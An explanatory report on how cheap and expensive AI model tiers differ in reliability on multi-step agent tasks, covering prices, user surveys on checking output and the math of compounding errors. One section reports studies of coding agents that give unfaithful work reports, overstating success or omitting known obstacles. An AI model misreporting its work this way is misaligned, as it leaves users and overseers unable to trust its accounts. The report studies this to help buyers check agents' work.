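# Reliability of small and large AI model tiers on multi-step tasks: measuring the gap and deciding what to check

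## Model tiers, multi-step tasks and reliability

Large language models are programs that produce text, computer code and instructions for other software in response to written requests. The companies that build them usually sell several versions, called model tiers, ranging from a small model that is fast and cheap to a large one that is slower and costs many times more. On a short request, such as sorting an email into one of five categories, a customer may see no difference between the cheapest tier and the most expensive. A difference can appear on a job that needs many actions in the right order, and even the expensive model may complete such a job once and fail at it the next day. Anyone who buys these models for real work has to find out how much more often the large one gets long jobs right, and how often either one gets the same job right again.

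### What the companies sell in December 2026

Providers charge by the token, a unit of text that is often a short word or a piece of a longer one, and they charge more for tokens the model writes than for tokens the customer sends. The table below lists standard rates for the main text models of three large providers. OpenAI's *Flagship models* gives the prices of its two newest models, and its help centre gives those of its two cheaper ones. Google's prices come from Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*, and Anthropic's from its *Models overview*. The third column condenses each company's own descriptions of its models. Google's are from Google Cloud's *Google models*, and those of the newest OpenAI models are from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

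| Provider | Model | What the provider recommends it for | Dollars per million tokens, in / out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Luna | Focused, high-volume tasks | 0.10 / 0.50 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Terra | Visual reasoning, computer use, writing | 1 / 5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | Everyday work | 2 / 10 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | The hardest projects | 8 / 40 |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Lightweight agent work at minimal cost | 0.30 / 2.50 |
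| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Long coding jobs and autonomous agents | 0.75 / 3.75 until 31 December, then 1.50 / 7.50 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Everyday coding and agent work | 1.50 / 7.50 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | Demanding coding and multi-step reasoning at low delay | 3 / 15 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | Deep work on complex real-world tasks | 4 / 20 |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Classification, extraction, routing | 0.10 / 0.50 for prompts up to 100,000 tokens |
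| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | A balance of speed and intelligence | 2 / 10 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | Long-running coding and knowledge work | 4 / 20 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | Demanding reasoning and long autonomous work | 8 / 40 |

Google also sells Gemini 4 Argon, at the same price as Carbon and with the same description.

The gap between two tiers depends heavily on which two are compared. Fable costs eighty times as much per token as Haiku, and Astra eighty times as much as Luna, but Opus costs only twice as much as Sonnet. A claim that "the small model does nearly as well as the large one" therefore means little without the names of the two models.

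Price ratios between models also change with discounts and prompt length. Google sold Carbon at half price until 30 November and is selling 3.8 Flash at half price until 31 December. Carbon therefore costs about 5.3 times as much as 3.8 Flash in December, but about 2.7 times as much in November and from January. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform*, Haiku's rates rise fivefold when the prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens. Above that length, Fable costs 16 times as much as Haiku instead of 80 times, which matters particularly for long jobs.

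Brand names are a poor guide to a model's place in the range. In the GPT-5.6 generation, OpenAI's *Models* ranked Sol as the flagship, above Terra and Luna. OpenAI then put Astra on top, and by September *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) described Sol as a mid-priced model. A test result for "Sol" without a version number could therefore refer to either the flagship or the mid-priced model. Google used the names Flash and Pro for years but named its Gemini 4 models after chemical elements. Other companies use the older names at quite different prices. The price table in *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available* (Franzen, 2026) lists a "Pro" model from the Chinese company Xiaomi at $0.435 per million input tokens, well under the price of Google's Flash.

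For these reasons, "flash" and "pro" are general names here. The flash tier is a provider's smaller, faster, cheaper model, whatever its brand name, and the pro tier is the same provider's larger, slower, more expensive one. Examples of such pairs are Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Carbon, Haiku and Opus, and Luna and Astra. "Smaller" and "larger" are partly inferences from price and speed, since Anthropic's overview, for example, lists both but not model size.

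Providers' descriptions show only roughly, at best, where a flash model stops being good enough. *Google launches Gemini 4 Hydrogen for everyday coding tasks* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Google reserves Carbon and Argon for deep reasoning over long jobs, which suggests a clear division of labour. Yet Google Cloud recommends 3.8 Flash for "long-horizon coding and autonomous agents", and *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presents the cheaper Gemini 4 model as "built for reliable agentic workflows". These one-line descriptions give no success rate and don't define "reliable". Feature lists don't help either, because all four current Claude models accept a million tokens of context, write up to 128,000 tokens and can use tools.

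Anthropic advises customers to start with Opus for most work and move up to Fable when their own tests show Opus falling short, which seems sensible. Token price alone isn't enough to decide between them. Franzen argues that the choice depends on how many tokens, retries and human corrections it takes to finish a job, and on some tasks the model with the lower token price costs more to run.

### Agents, harnesses and a hotel booking

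A guest writes to the help desk of a hotel chain. She has a three-night booking at €120 a night that begins tomorrow evening, and she wants to move it to the following week, when the same room costs €140 a night. The chain's written policy lets guests move a flexible booking but not a prepaid one. A change less than 48 hours before check-in carries a €40 fee, and if the new nights cost more, the guest pays the difference. The help desk must state the full amount and get the guest's agreement before it changes anything.

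Handled properly, the request takes seven steps:

1. Find the booking.
2. Check that it is a flexible one.
3. Look up whether the room is free on the new dates, and at what price.
4. Work out the amount due: €60 for the dearer nights plus the €40 fee, so €100.
5. Tell the guest the amount and wait for her to agree.
6. Change the booking.
7. Charge her card and send a confirmation.

A language model can do very little of this on its own, because it only produces text. It needs a harness, which is the software that gives a model tools, instructions and limits. Here the harness supplies the guest's message, the policy, and tools for finding a booking by its number, searching for free rooms, changing a booking and charging a card. It might also stop the work after thirty actions, or pass any charge above €500 to a member of staff.

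When the model needs the booking, it writes a tool call, which is a short request in a fixed format with the name of the tool and the booking number. The harness runs the tool and adds the result to the text in front of the model, and the model then writes its next message or tool call. An agent is a model that works in this loop, choosing each action based on the last result until the job is finished or the harness stops it. The text in front of the model usually grows with every turn, so a long job can pass a threshold like Haiku's 100,000 tokens.

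An agent's score thus depends on both the model and the harness. Anthropic, for example, advertises a harness optimised for its own models. A badly written tool description or a tight limit on actions can make a good model fail. If two tiers are tested in different harnesses, the harnesses may account for some of the difference in their scores.

The booking change is a multi-step task, a sequence of dependent actions in which an early mistake can spoil the result. Suppose the agent overlooks how soon check-in is and leaves out the fee at step 4. It quotes €60, the guest agrees, and it changes the booking, charges €60 and sends a confirmation. The agent carries out steps 5 to 7 correctly except that the amount is wrong. The guest has no reason to complain, and a manager who reads only the confirmation sees nothing wrong. Doing the steps in the wrong order can do more damage. If the agent changes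 the booking before the guest has agreed and she then refuses the price, someone else may already have taken her original room.

A task is multi-step in this sense when each step builds on the ones before it, as in the booking change. A small difference between two models at each step can then grow into a large one by the end. Translating two hundred unrelated sentences is a long task but not a multi-step one, because a mistake in the fifth sentence doesn't affect the sixth. A wrong answer to "When does breakfast end?" doesn't affect any later step either.

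### Capability and reliability

Capability is whether a model can complete a task at all, so one success is enough to show it. Reliability is how dependably the model completes the same task over repeated runs. A tester could see the difference by restoring the hotel's database to the same starting state and giving the agent the same request ten times. An agent that gets it right on eight of the ten runs has shown that it can change a booking, but it would mishandle about one guest in five.

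Identical requests can produce different results because a model usually picks each token partly at random from a weighted set of likely continuations. Most of these picks don't affect the result, but occasionally one does. For example, the agent may quote a price before it has looked at the check-in time, and everything that follows relies on that quote. Real guests add further variation by asking for the same thing in different words.

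The best direct evidence on this distinction comes from *New Paper*, in which Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan summarize a longer study of agent reliability. They tested agents built on fourteen models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released over eighteen months. One set of tasks was for general assistants, and the other simulated customer service, which is close to the booking example. The researchers ran each task five times, reworded instructions, injected faults into the tools, and asked the agents how confident they were that they had succeeded. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt under identical conditions, and scores for consistency of outcome ranged from 30% to 75%. Accuracy improved substantially over the eighteen months, but reliability improved only modestly. The models are older than those in the table above, so the exact figures may no longer hold,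 and the researchers call their findings tentative.

Rabanser and colleagues use "reliability" more broadly than the definition given here. They include consistency, robustness to changed conditions, the agent's ability to predict its own failures, and the severity of those failures. The narrower meaning is easier to measure and is the one a buyer encounters first. It requires success as well as consistency, so an agent that omits the €40 fee on every run is not reliable in this sense.

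In their results, larger models did better on some of these dimensions, including robustness, but greater size sometimes made consistency worse. The researchers observe that larger models have a wider range of behaviour and can vary more from run to run. An agent that knows four ways to handle a booking change may not choose the same one each time. A buyer therefore has to measure the larger model's reliability rather than assume it. These results don't show that a pro tier is less reliable than a flash tier in the sense used here, since a model can vary more in its behaviour and still succeed more often.

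Rabanser and colleagues think that, at least for unsupervised agents in high-stakes settings, the pattern of failures will matter until success rates reach somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999%. For a hotel chain with 10,000 booking changes a month, 99% success leaves 100 wrong bookings and 99.9% leaves ten. Whether ten is tolerable depends on what each one costs to fix, which differs greatly between a missed €40 fee and a family with no room.

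Most published test results still give only the average success rate, which can hide both kinds of difference. Suppose the help desk receives 1,000 messages, of which 900 are simple questions and 100 are booking changes. The flash model answers 98% of the questions correctly and completes 50% of the changes, while the pro model manages 99% and 80%. Their averages are 93.2% and 97.1%, a gap of about four points, although the gap on booking changes is thirty. The flash model's 50% is also an average, and it could describe two different agents. One might always succeed on half of the booking changes and always fail on the rest, in which case the hotel can learn to recognise the requests that fail and send them to the pro model or to staff. The other might succeed on every booking change about half the time, so no request is safe to leave unchecked. Both agents have the same expected score when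 each task is run once. Telling them apart requires repeated runs and a measure such as pass^k, the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed.

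## Why users check the output again

An agent that gets eight out of ten booking changes right does not flag the two it gets wrong, so with either tier somebody has to check the results to find them. Several organisations have asked people how far they trust AI output and what they do with it, but few have published how often people check it.

### What people say they do

Stack Overflow (2026), which runs a question-and-answer site for programmers, received 30,903 responses to its latest annual survey of people who work in technology. It asked how much they trust the output of AI tools or agents in their workflow, and 14,304 of them chose one of these answers:

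| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| Not sure / I do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Almost half said their trust depends on how easily they can verify the output, but they may not actually verify it. A programmer could choose this answer because she runs every piece of code before using it, or because she knows that she could. About 93% called it at least somewhat important that AI answers cite their sources, which doesn't measure checking either. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) has the closest figure to a measure of checking. In it, 16% said they visit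 Stack Overflow more often to check where an AI answer came from, a smaller share than the year before.

The 2025 edition, which had more than 49,000 respondents, instead measured trust in the accuracy of AI tools. According to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), 46% distrusted it, 33% trusted it, and only 3% trusted it highly. Stack Overflow also reports trust in 2025 as 29% in *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) and as 31% on the 2026 results page.

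These discrepancies matter less than Stack Overflow's comparison, in which 87% of respondents now have some trust in AI output, up from 31%. The 87% includes every answer in the table except the last two, so it counts people who trust AI only for low-risk tasks. If trust means trusting AI for many tasks, the 2026 figure is 23%, and trust seems to have fallen. Neither comparison is sound, because the two editions asked different questions. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* documents similar changes in how the survey asks about AI use and identifies professional developers.

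Stack Overflow also gains commercially if programmers want human sources behind AI answers, because it promotes its site as a source of human-verified knowledge and sells data and software for AI systems. Workday, which sells personnel software, and Resume Now, which sells résumé tools, also publish surveys about AI at work and have products to promote.

Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports what workers do with AI output, which surveys of trust leave out. The research organisation surveyed 1,106 employed US adults between 10 and 19 July 2026, using a panel that Ipsos recruits by sampling addresses. One question covered how much workers edited what AI produced for ten common tasks, such as analysing data and maintaining records. They used 66% of outputs unchanged or with only minor edits, including 6% with no changes at all. They revised 27% more extensively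 and heavily reworked or mostly redid 5%. Roughly one AI-assisted task in six took longer than before. Checking may account for some of that extra time, but Epoch AI did not ask about checking.

*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analyses 527 written accounts from researchers who program, nearly all of them in the United States, collected in July and August 2025. Each researcher described one occasion when they used an AI tool and how they decided whether its output was acceptable. Of the 506 usable accounts, 470 mentioned at least one method. Just over half (52.8%) mentioned running the code, 22.5% inspecting its output, 19.4% reading the code, and 16.2% looking at a chart it produced. Only 2.8% mentioned automated tests, and 2.0% a review by another person.

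The figure for tests may be too low, because O'Brien and colleagues counted "I tested it" as running the code unless the account clearly described a set of tests. Of the same people, 28.7% said they regularly use unit tests, which are small automatic checks on separate parts of a program, but most of them apparently didn't use one this time or didn't mention it. Skipping unit tests may be reasonable for a one-off chart. It's less reassuring that people's confidence in their own evaluation wasn't reliably associated with the methods they reported. Their confidence in the tool and in their own ability predicted it better.

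METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran the survey closest to what a buyer would want to know. Between February and April 2026 it asked 349 technical workers, among other things, how they review AI work. Its write-up covers productivity and leaves the answers about review for later analysis. Those answers would be of limited use anyway, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR also gives a reason to be careful with every survey of this kind, since people in its early 2025 study overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by an average of 40 percentage points. People who misjudge their own time that badly may also misjudge how much they check.

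### Why the answers seem to conflict

Programmers say they distrust AI or trust only what they can verify, while workers in general keep two-thirds of outputs almost unchanged. Much of this conflict arises because the surveys asked different questions.

A low rate of editing does not show how much users check. A worker might ask for a letter to a client, read every line, compare the figures with the contract and change one word. She could truthfully tell Stack Overflow that she trusts output she can easily verify, and tell Epoch AI that she made minor edits. A colleague who changed one word without reading the rest would give Epoch AI the same answer.

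Occupation may explain some of the rest. A programmer can often run code in seconds, but someone who receives a summary of a sixty-page contract has to read the contract to check it. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied on AI more when its output took more effort to check, which would support this explanation. The surveys can't confirm it, though, because people in different occupations answered different questions, and Epoch AI reports only one figure for edits across all ten tasks. Experience seems to matter less, since beginners and veterans among the researchers who program reported much the same methods.

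The evidence on stakes is better, but it mostly concerns which jobs people give to AI. In the 2026 table, about a third of respondents set their limit at low-risk tasks or at important decisions. Stack Overflow reports that 67% of developers who work with AI use it to write code in areas they know, while only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. The 2025 answers were similar. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping* reports that 76% of developers did not plan to use AI for some system-critical work. About 40% rated AI tools poor or very poor at complex tasks, and 4.4% said the tools handled such tasks very well.

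So people often deal with high stakes by keeping the work away from AI rather than by checking it more carefully. Epoch AI's 66% figure covers only jobs that workers had already decided to give to AI, so an employer who sent every job to a model should expect more rewriting. None of these surveys shows whether the same person checks a risky output more closely than a trivial one.

### Almost right, and right only some of the time

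Much of the checking happens because AI tools produce solutions that are almost right. This was the most common complaint in the 2025 developer survey, chosen by 66% of respondents, while 45% said debugging AI-written code took more time than expected. The company's blog post reverses the two figures, but the survey chart reproduced by The Decoder gives 66% for almost-right solutions, as does ADTmag.

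A plainly wrong answer often does little harm, because the program crashes or the guest complains and someone fixes it. A nearly correct one can contain a silent defect, which is an error in an output that looks finished and correct, such as the hotel's confirmation for €60 with the €40 fee missing. To catch the mistake, the manager has to open the booking, look up the policy and work out the amount herself, which repeats part of the agent's job. In 2025, 75% of developers told Stack Overflow that they would still ask another person for help when they don't trust an AI answer. That doesn't protect them against silent defects, because they ask only when they already doubt the answer.

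The hotel can't safely stop checking after a series of good results either. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents often fail at tasks they have already completed under identical conditions. Suppose an agent gets 90% of booking changes right, and each result is independent of the others. A manager who checks the first five has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of seeing no mistakes. She might well then let the agent work alone, and about one booking change in ten would be wrong.

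### Reports that do not match the work

When an agent works for an hour, the user rarely follows each tool call. She reads the agent's final report and may look further only if something in it seems odd. A false report can therefore hide a mistake and also give her no reason to look for it.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in programming, using SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between software developers and coding agents. The paper calls a claim about the agent's own work unfaithful if it is false or if the agent's records don't support it. This doesn't depend on whether the job succeeded, since an agent can report a failure accurately or misdescribe work it completed successfully.

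Yang and colleagues drew 500 sessions at random and took one report from each where they could, which left 435 after exclusions. One of them compared every report with the record of what the agent had done up to that point, and another verified the labels. They counted a claim as unfaithful only if the records contradicted it or it went beyond what the records established. A missing test was not enough. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37%), and two or more in 100 of those.

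To see what kinds of claims go wrong, they classified 339 claims from a separate set of cases in which a developer challenged a statement and the agent then admitted or corrected the error. A few claims fall into more than one category, so the shares add up to slightly more than 100%.

| Kind of unfaithful claim | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | An agent raised the default number of search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything. The search page still asked for 100. |
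| Misreported observations | 13.3% | An agent reported 14 pending items on a to-do list that had ten. |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | An agent presented one possible cause of missing sound as the established cause. |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent reported a fix as live and healthy, but the health check was for an older version. |

Many of these reports described work that the agent had actually done. In one case, an agent combined two sets of changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the code to the wrong place, so the pull request (a proposed change that awaits approval) did not yet contain it. The agent fixed this only after the user questioned the report. The tests did not check whether the work had been delivered, so a manager who asks only whether they passed would accept this report. Similarly, a successful card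 payment at the hotel shows that the agent charged the guest, but the amount could still be wrong.

In another case, an agent tested a plug-in using a stand-in for the program it was meant to run inside. The test took 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plug-in would start normally. It froze on the user's next attempt. Yang and colleagues suggest that a faithful report would have included the test result, mentioned the stand-in, and noted that nobody had yet tried the plug-in in the real program. The user would then have known what to check.

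After a developer challenged a claim, resolving it took an average of 4.3 more developer turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were three turns and 5.6 minutes, but a tenth of cases took more than 32 minutes. These times exclude the gaps when the developer was reading and thinking, so they don't measure human labour. Developers expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages about the disputed claims, compared with 18% of messages from other sessions. Some of that dissatisfaction may have been with the broken software rather than the agent's report.

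The researchers also tried to automate the check. Their detector uses GPT-6 Astra, with instructions based on the categories above, to compare each claim with the agent's records. It flagged 87% of the claims they had labelled unfaithful, and 91% of its flags were correct. When they simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60%, and 79% of its flags were correct. A second model can evidently take over some of the checking, but it needs the records and detailed instructions, and it still misses some unfaithful claims. The scores depend on the researchers' own labels, which may share some of the detector's errors.

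The 37% can't be generalized to all agents, because the developers in SWE-chat work on public projects and chose to log their sessions, which makes them early adopters. The collection may also lack sessions whose results the developers threw away. The figure includes errors that may not affect the work itself, such as a wrong count of to-do items. But the true share in these reports could be higher, because the researchers did not count a claim as unfaithful when the records were inconclusive. Despite these limits, a rate this high supports their advice to check reports routinely instead of waiting for a reason to be suspicious.

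An agent can also mislead by leaving something out. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. In two tests, however, the new models were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" (system card summary, quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). A missing file is one example of such an obstacle. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's account of its safety tests, covers this behavior under the heading "Blocker Deception".

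"Known" means the agent had met the problem and still didn't mention it. At the hotel, an agent might fail to open the current list of fees, use an old figure and send a tidy summary that doesn't mention the list. A reader can check a false statement against the records, but to catch an omission she has to know what the agent should have looked at. OpenAI says extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. A buyer who runs the same models in a different harness may therefore see more of them.

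### No answers by tier

The increase affected both the mid-priced Sol and the more expensive Astra, so paying for the larger model did not prevent it. But OpenAI compared both with an older model, so its comparison doesn't show which of the two leaves out more. Yang and colleagues don't give separate rates for small and large models either.

None of the surveys breaks down its answers on trust, checking or rework by model tier. Stack Overflow asked in 2025 which models people use, and 45% of professional developers used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models, but it did not report trust for each model. Among the researchers O'Brien and colleagues studied, 62% named ChatGPT as their main tool, but ChatGPT has offered models of several sizes, so the name doesn't identify the tier. The surveys therefore can't show whether a model's tier affects how much users check its output. People may check flash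 output more because it contains more mistakes, or they may check whatever they are about to send to a client, whichever model produced it.

Asking survey respondents which model they used would not be enough to show which tier needs more checking. Many users presumably send their hardest jobs to the pro tier, so they would have good reason to check its output more often, even if it made fewer mistakes than the flash tier on the same jobs. A survey would have to compare checking on similar tasks with similar stakes, and it would still depend on people remembering how much they checked. A buyer can compare the tiers more directly by running both on the same tasks and counting the mistakes.

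## How small differences per step grow over a long task

When a buyer tests both tiers on the same tasks, the measured gap between them depends on how long the tasks are. A small difference in reliability at each step can grow into a large gap in success rate over a long task, but the gap can close again on a much longer one, because both models then fail nearly every time.

### Multiplying the steps

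Suppose a task has n steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. If a single mistake spoils the result, the chance of getting the first two steps right is p × p, and the chance of getting the whole task right is pⁿ.

The table applies this to two imaginary models, a flash model that gets 99% of steps right and a pro model that gets 99.5% right. The tier gap is the pro model's score minus the flash model's.

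| Steps in the task | Flash model succeeds | Pro model succeeds | Tier gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 99.5% | 0.5 |
| 10 | 90.4% | 95.1% | 4.7 |
| 50 | 60.5% | 77.8% | 17.3 |
| 100 | 36.6% | 60.6% | 24.0 |
| 138 | 25.0% | 50.1% | 25.1 |
| 200 | 13.4% | 36.7% | 23.3 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 8.2% | 7.5 |
| 1,000 | under 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.7 |

On single steps the models differ by half a percentage point, or half a task in a test of a hundred. On the hotel's seven-step booking change, they would differ by only about three points. The gap peaks at about 138 steps and then shrinks. A tester who used only one-step questions, or only thousand-step projects, would find the two models about equally good and miss the large gap between them on hundred-step jobs.

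When one model makes half as many mistakes per step as another, and both make few, the gap between their success rates peaks at about 25 points. In this example, 0.995² is almost exactly 0.99, so the flash model's success rate at any task length is very nearly the square of the pro model's. If the pro model completes a share x of the tasks, the gap is about x − x², which reaches its maximum of 25 points when x is one half.

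A gap in percentage points can also understate the difference between models on very long tasks. At 500 steps, the pro model succeeds about twelve times as often as the flash model, although neither is much use unless someone checks and repairs its work.

The same reasoning gives the task length that a model completes half the time. Setting pⁿ equal to 0.5 and solving for n gives ln 0.5 ÷ ln p, which is 69 steps for the flash model and 138 for the pro model. Halving the error rate doubles the length. If the hotel wants 95% of jobs done correctly, 0.95 replaces 0.5 in the formula, and the limit drops to five steps for the flash model and ten for the pro model.

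*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that scores on short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. Raising accuracy per step from 90% to 90.5% adds less than half a step to the length of task a model completes half the time. Raising it from 99% to 99.5% adds 69 steps. On short questions, both improvements appear as the same half-point gain.

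### A task with nothing to plan

Accuracy per step is hard to measure in real work, because a job can fail through a bad plan, a missing fact or a mistake in carrying out a good plan. Sinha and colleagues isolated the third kind of failure by giving each model the facts and the plan. The facts were in a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. The plan was a sequence of these words, given one per turn. On each turn, the model had to look up the word's number, add it to a running total and reply with the new total.

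One experiment tested four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model and three sizes of Google's Gemma3, all answering without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest model in each family got the first turn right almost every time. But by the fifteenth turn, even the best model, the largest Qwen3, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Smaller models generally lasted for fewer turns.

This matches the upper half of the table, where models that look equal on one step differ clearly after several. It is also evidence that a larger model can be worth paying for on work that needs no special knowledge or planning. The models compared are different sizes from one family, which is close to comparing tiers, but they are much smaller than the ones companies now sell as their best.

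The results don't exactly fit a constant success rate per turn. A model with a constant rate and even odds of getting all 15 turns right would get about 95.5% of turns right, including the first, whereas these models began close to 100% and became less accurate on individual turns as the run went on. The decline wasn't just old mistakes carried forward, because the researchers counted a turn as correct whenever the model added properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

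When tested on each task separately, the models looked up numbers and added pairs of numbers almost perfectly over long runs. They had more trouble when they also had to keep a running total. An agent handling a booking must similarly remember the fee, the new dates and whether the guest has agreed while it works on something else.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Accuracy could fall over a run because the model's context gets longer, or because the context contains more and more of the model's own mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history of each run so that a chosen share of the earlier totals was wrong, then measured accuracy on turn 100.

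Both causes mattered. Even with an entirely correct history, the smaller models did worse on turn 100 than on turn 1, but models with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) were almost perfect. As the researchers put more errors into the history, accuracy on turn 100 fell for all models, including the largest. They call this self-conditioning and suggest that it happens because developers train language models to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of errors is likely to continue with another error.

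Self-conditioning can't lower the success rates in the table above, because there the first mistake already fails the whole task. It matters when an agent could still repair that mistake, or when a partly correct result has some value. To see whether it happens outside their artificial task, the researchers read descriptions of failed runs from three tests of agents. They judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures, depending on the test, looked like self-conditioning. These estimates are loose because they depend on a reader's view of why each run failed.

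Many current models can write out long reasoning before they reply, and developers train them to do this by rewarding correct results. When Sinha and colleagues turned on this reasoning in the Qwen3 models, accuracy on turn 100 stayed steady even if every earlier answer in the history was wrong. One possible reason is that the training steers models toward a correct answer instead of a likely continuation. Another is that the reasoning from earlier turns is no longer in the text, so the model works on each turn afresh. Merely asking the Gemma3 models to reason step by step did not remove the effect of earlier errors.

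Thinking also let models do far more in one turn. Without written reasoning, none of the models in this part of the study could reliably add up more than about six words. With thinking, OpenAI's GPT-5 handled 2,176 words with at least 80% accuracy, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Those models are now more than a year old, but a gap that wide suggests that two tiers can differ greatly on long work even when both think first. Larger models still did better than smaller ones with thinking or step-by-step reasoning switched on. Taking the majority answer from several quick attempts by a smaller model brought only a small gain, so a buyer can't count on replacing a pro model with repeated runs of a flash model.

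Thinking may not protect a model in every setting. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro problems to solve after inserting wrong answers to the same problems into the conversation as the model's own earlier replies. Accuracy fell by an average of 36% in coding and 37% in spatial reasoning. On the spatial problems it fell for all three models, including Gemini, which was thinking before it answered, though with a fairly small allowance of 2,048 tokens. A model may be more likely to repeat a wrong answer to the same question than a wrong total from an earlier turn. In tests with smaller models, five earlier mistakes did more damage than one.

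One remedy is to remove the mistakes from the history. Sinha and colleagues found that models lasted longer when they were given only the most recent turns. This works for a running total because the model needs only the latest total. But a hotel agent without the start of the conversation might no longer have the guest's request.

Editing the history can also backfire if the mistake has already had consequences. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) paused agents at 319 points where they had saved a wrong value, such as the wrong venue in a weekly plan. Two other models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, then took over, and the researchers counted how many of the next few entries were right at the end.

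The new models got 50% of these entries right when the history was unaltered. This fell to 44% when the researchers changed the history to show the agent saving the correct value, although the wrong value was still in place. With a truthful note that identified the mistake and gave the correct value, the models got 66% right, compared with 51% with an uninformative note of the same length. The false record and the truthful note also differed in other ways, such as who appeared to have written them, so honesty may not explain the whole difference. Even so, if the agent has moved a guest to the wrong week, the harness should include a note about the error for the next model, and should not remove the error from the record.

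### Mistakes that the agent repairs

Agents often fix their own mistakes, although the simple model treats every mistake as final. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,259 recorded runs of agents that used desktop programs and websites. Two AI models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every mark. Without help, the agents recovered from 54.8% of errors in desktop tasks and 32.8% in web tasks, and half of these recoveries took no more than two or three steps.

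Repairing half of all mistakes has the same effect in the formula as making half as many, because only unrepaired mistakes make the task fail. In the desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6% of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.9%. If both made a mistake on 1% of steps, they would complete about 58% and 71% of hundred-step tasks at those recovery rates. Both models belong to the same tier, but the calculation shows how a gap could arise between tiers even if their models made mistakes equally often. A test of single questions would not reveal this gap.

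Fixing errors seems to help only when the agent fixes all of them. Among the 727 runs that contained errors, agents finished the task in 60.0% of runs where they fixed every error, 18.0% where they fixed some, and 20.6% where they fixed none. The similar rates for some and none partly support the assumption that one remaining error is enough to spoil a task, but the assumption is too strict, since about a fifth of the runs with no fixes still succeeded. The comparison can't show how much the fixes themselves helped, because errors in easy tasks are probably easier to fix.

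An agent may also have to notice a mistake before repairing it. A click in the wrong box usually produces a strange result on the screen, but a missing €40 fee doesn't, so recovery rates from desktop tasks probably overstate how often an agent would catch a mistake with no visible sign.

### A half-life for agents

Real jobs rarely come divided into countable steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, instead measured a task's length by the time a person would need to do it. In his model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each of those minutes, so its success rate halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, called the half-life. This is pⁿ with minutes in place of steps. If h is the half-life, the chance of completing a task of length t is 0.5 raised to the power t ÷ h.

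Doubling the length of a task therefore squares the success rate. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks should complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. The longest task an agent can do at a required success rate is about a third of the half-life for 80% success, a seventh for 90% and a seventieth for 99%.

Ord compared this curve with METR's results for agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research, and judged that it fit about as well as METR's own curve, which has two adjustable numbers instead of one. METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete 59-minute tasks half the time and 15-minute tasks 80% of the time. Ord's model predicts an 80% success rate at 19 minutes instead of 15, a difference within the margin of error. He did not run a formal statistical test, and he presented the constant rate as a starting point.

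Later tests have produced conflicting results. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, ran ten open models on 396 tasks, three times each, and concluded that success falls faster than pⁿ predicts. They treated long tasks as four times the length of short ones. One Qwen3 model completed 76% of the short tasks, which predicts 0.76⁴, or 33%, for the long ones, but it completed only 22%. This is weak evidence for a general rule, because eight of the ten models, including the three strongest, did better on long tasks than the same calculation predicts.

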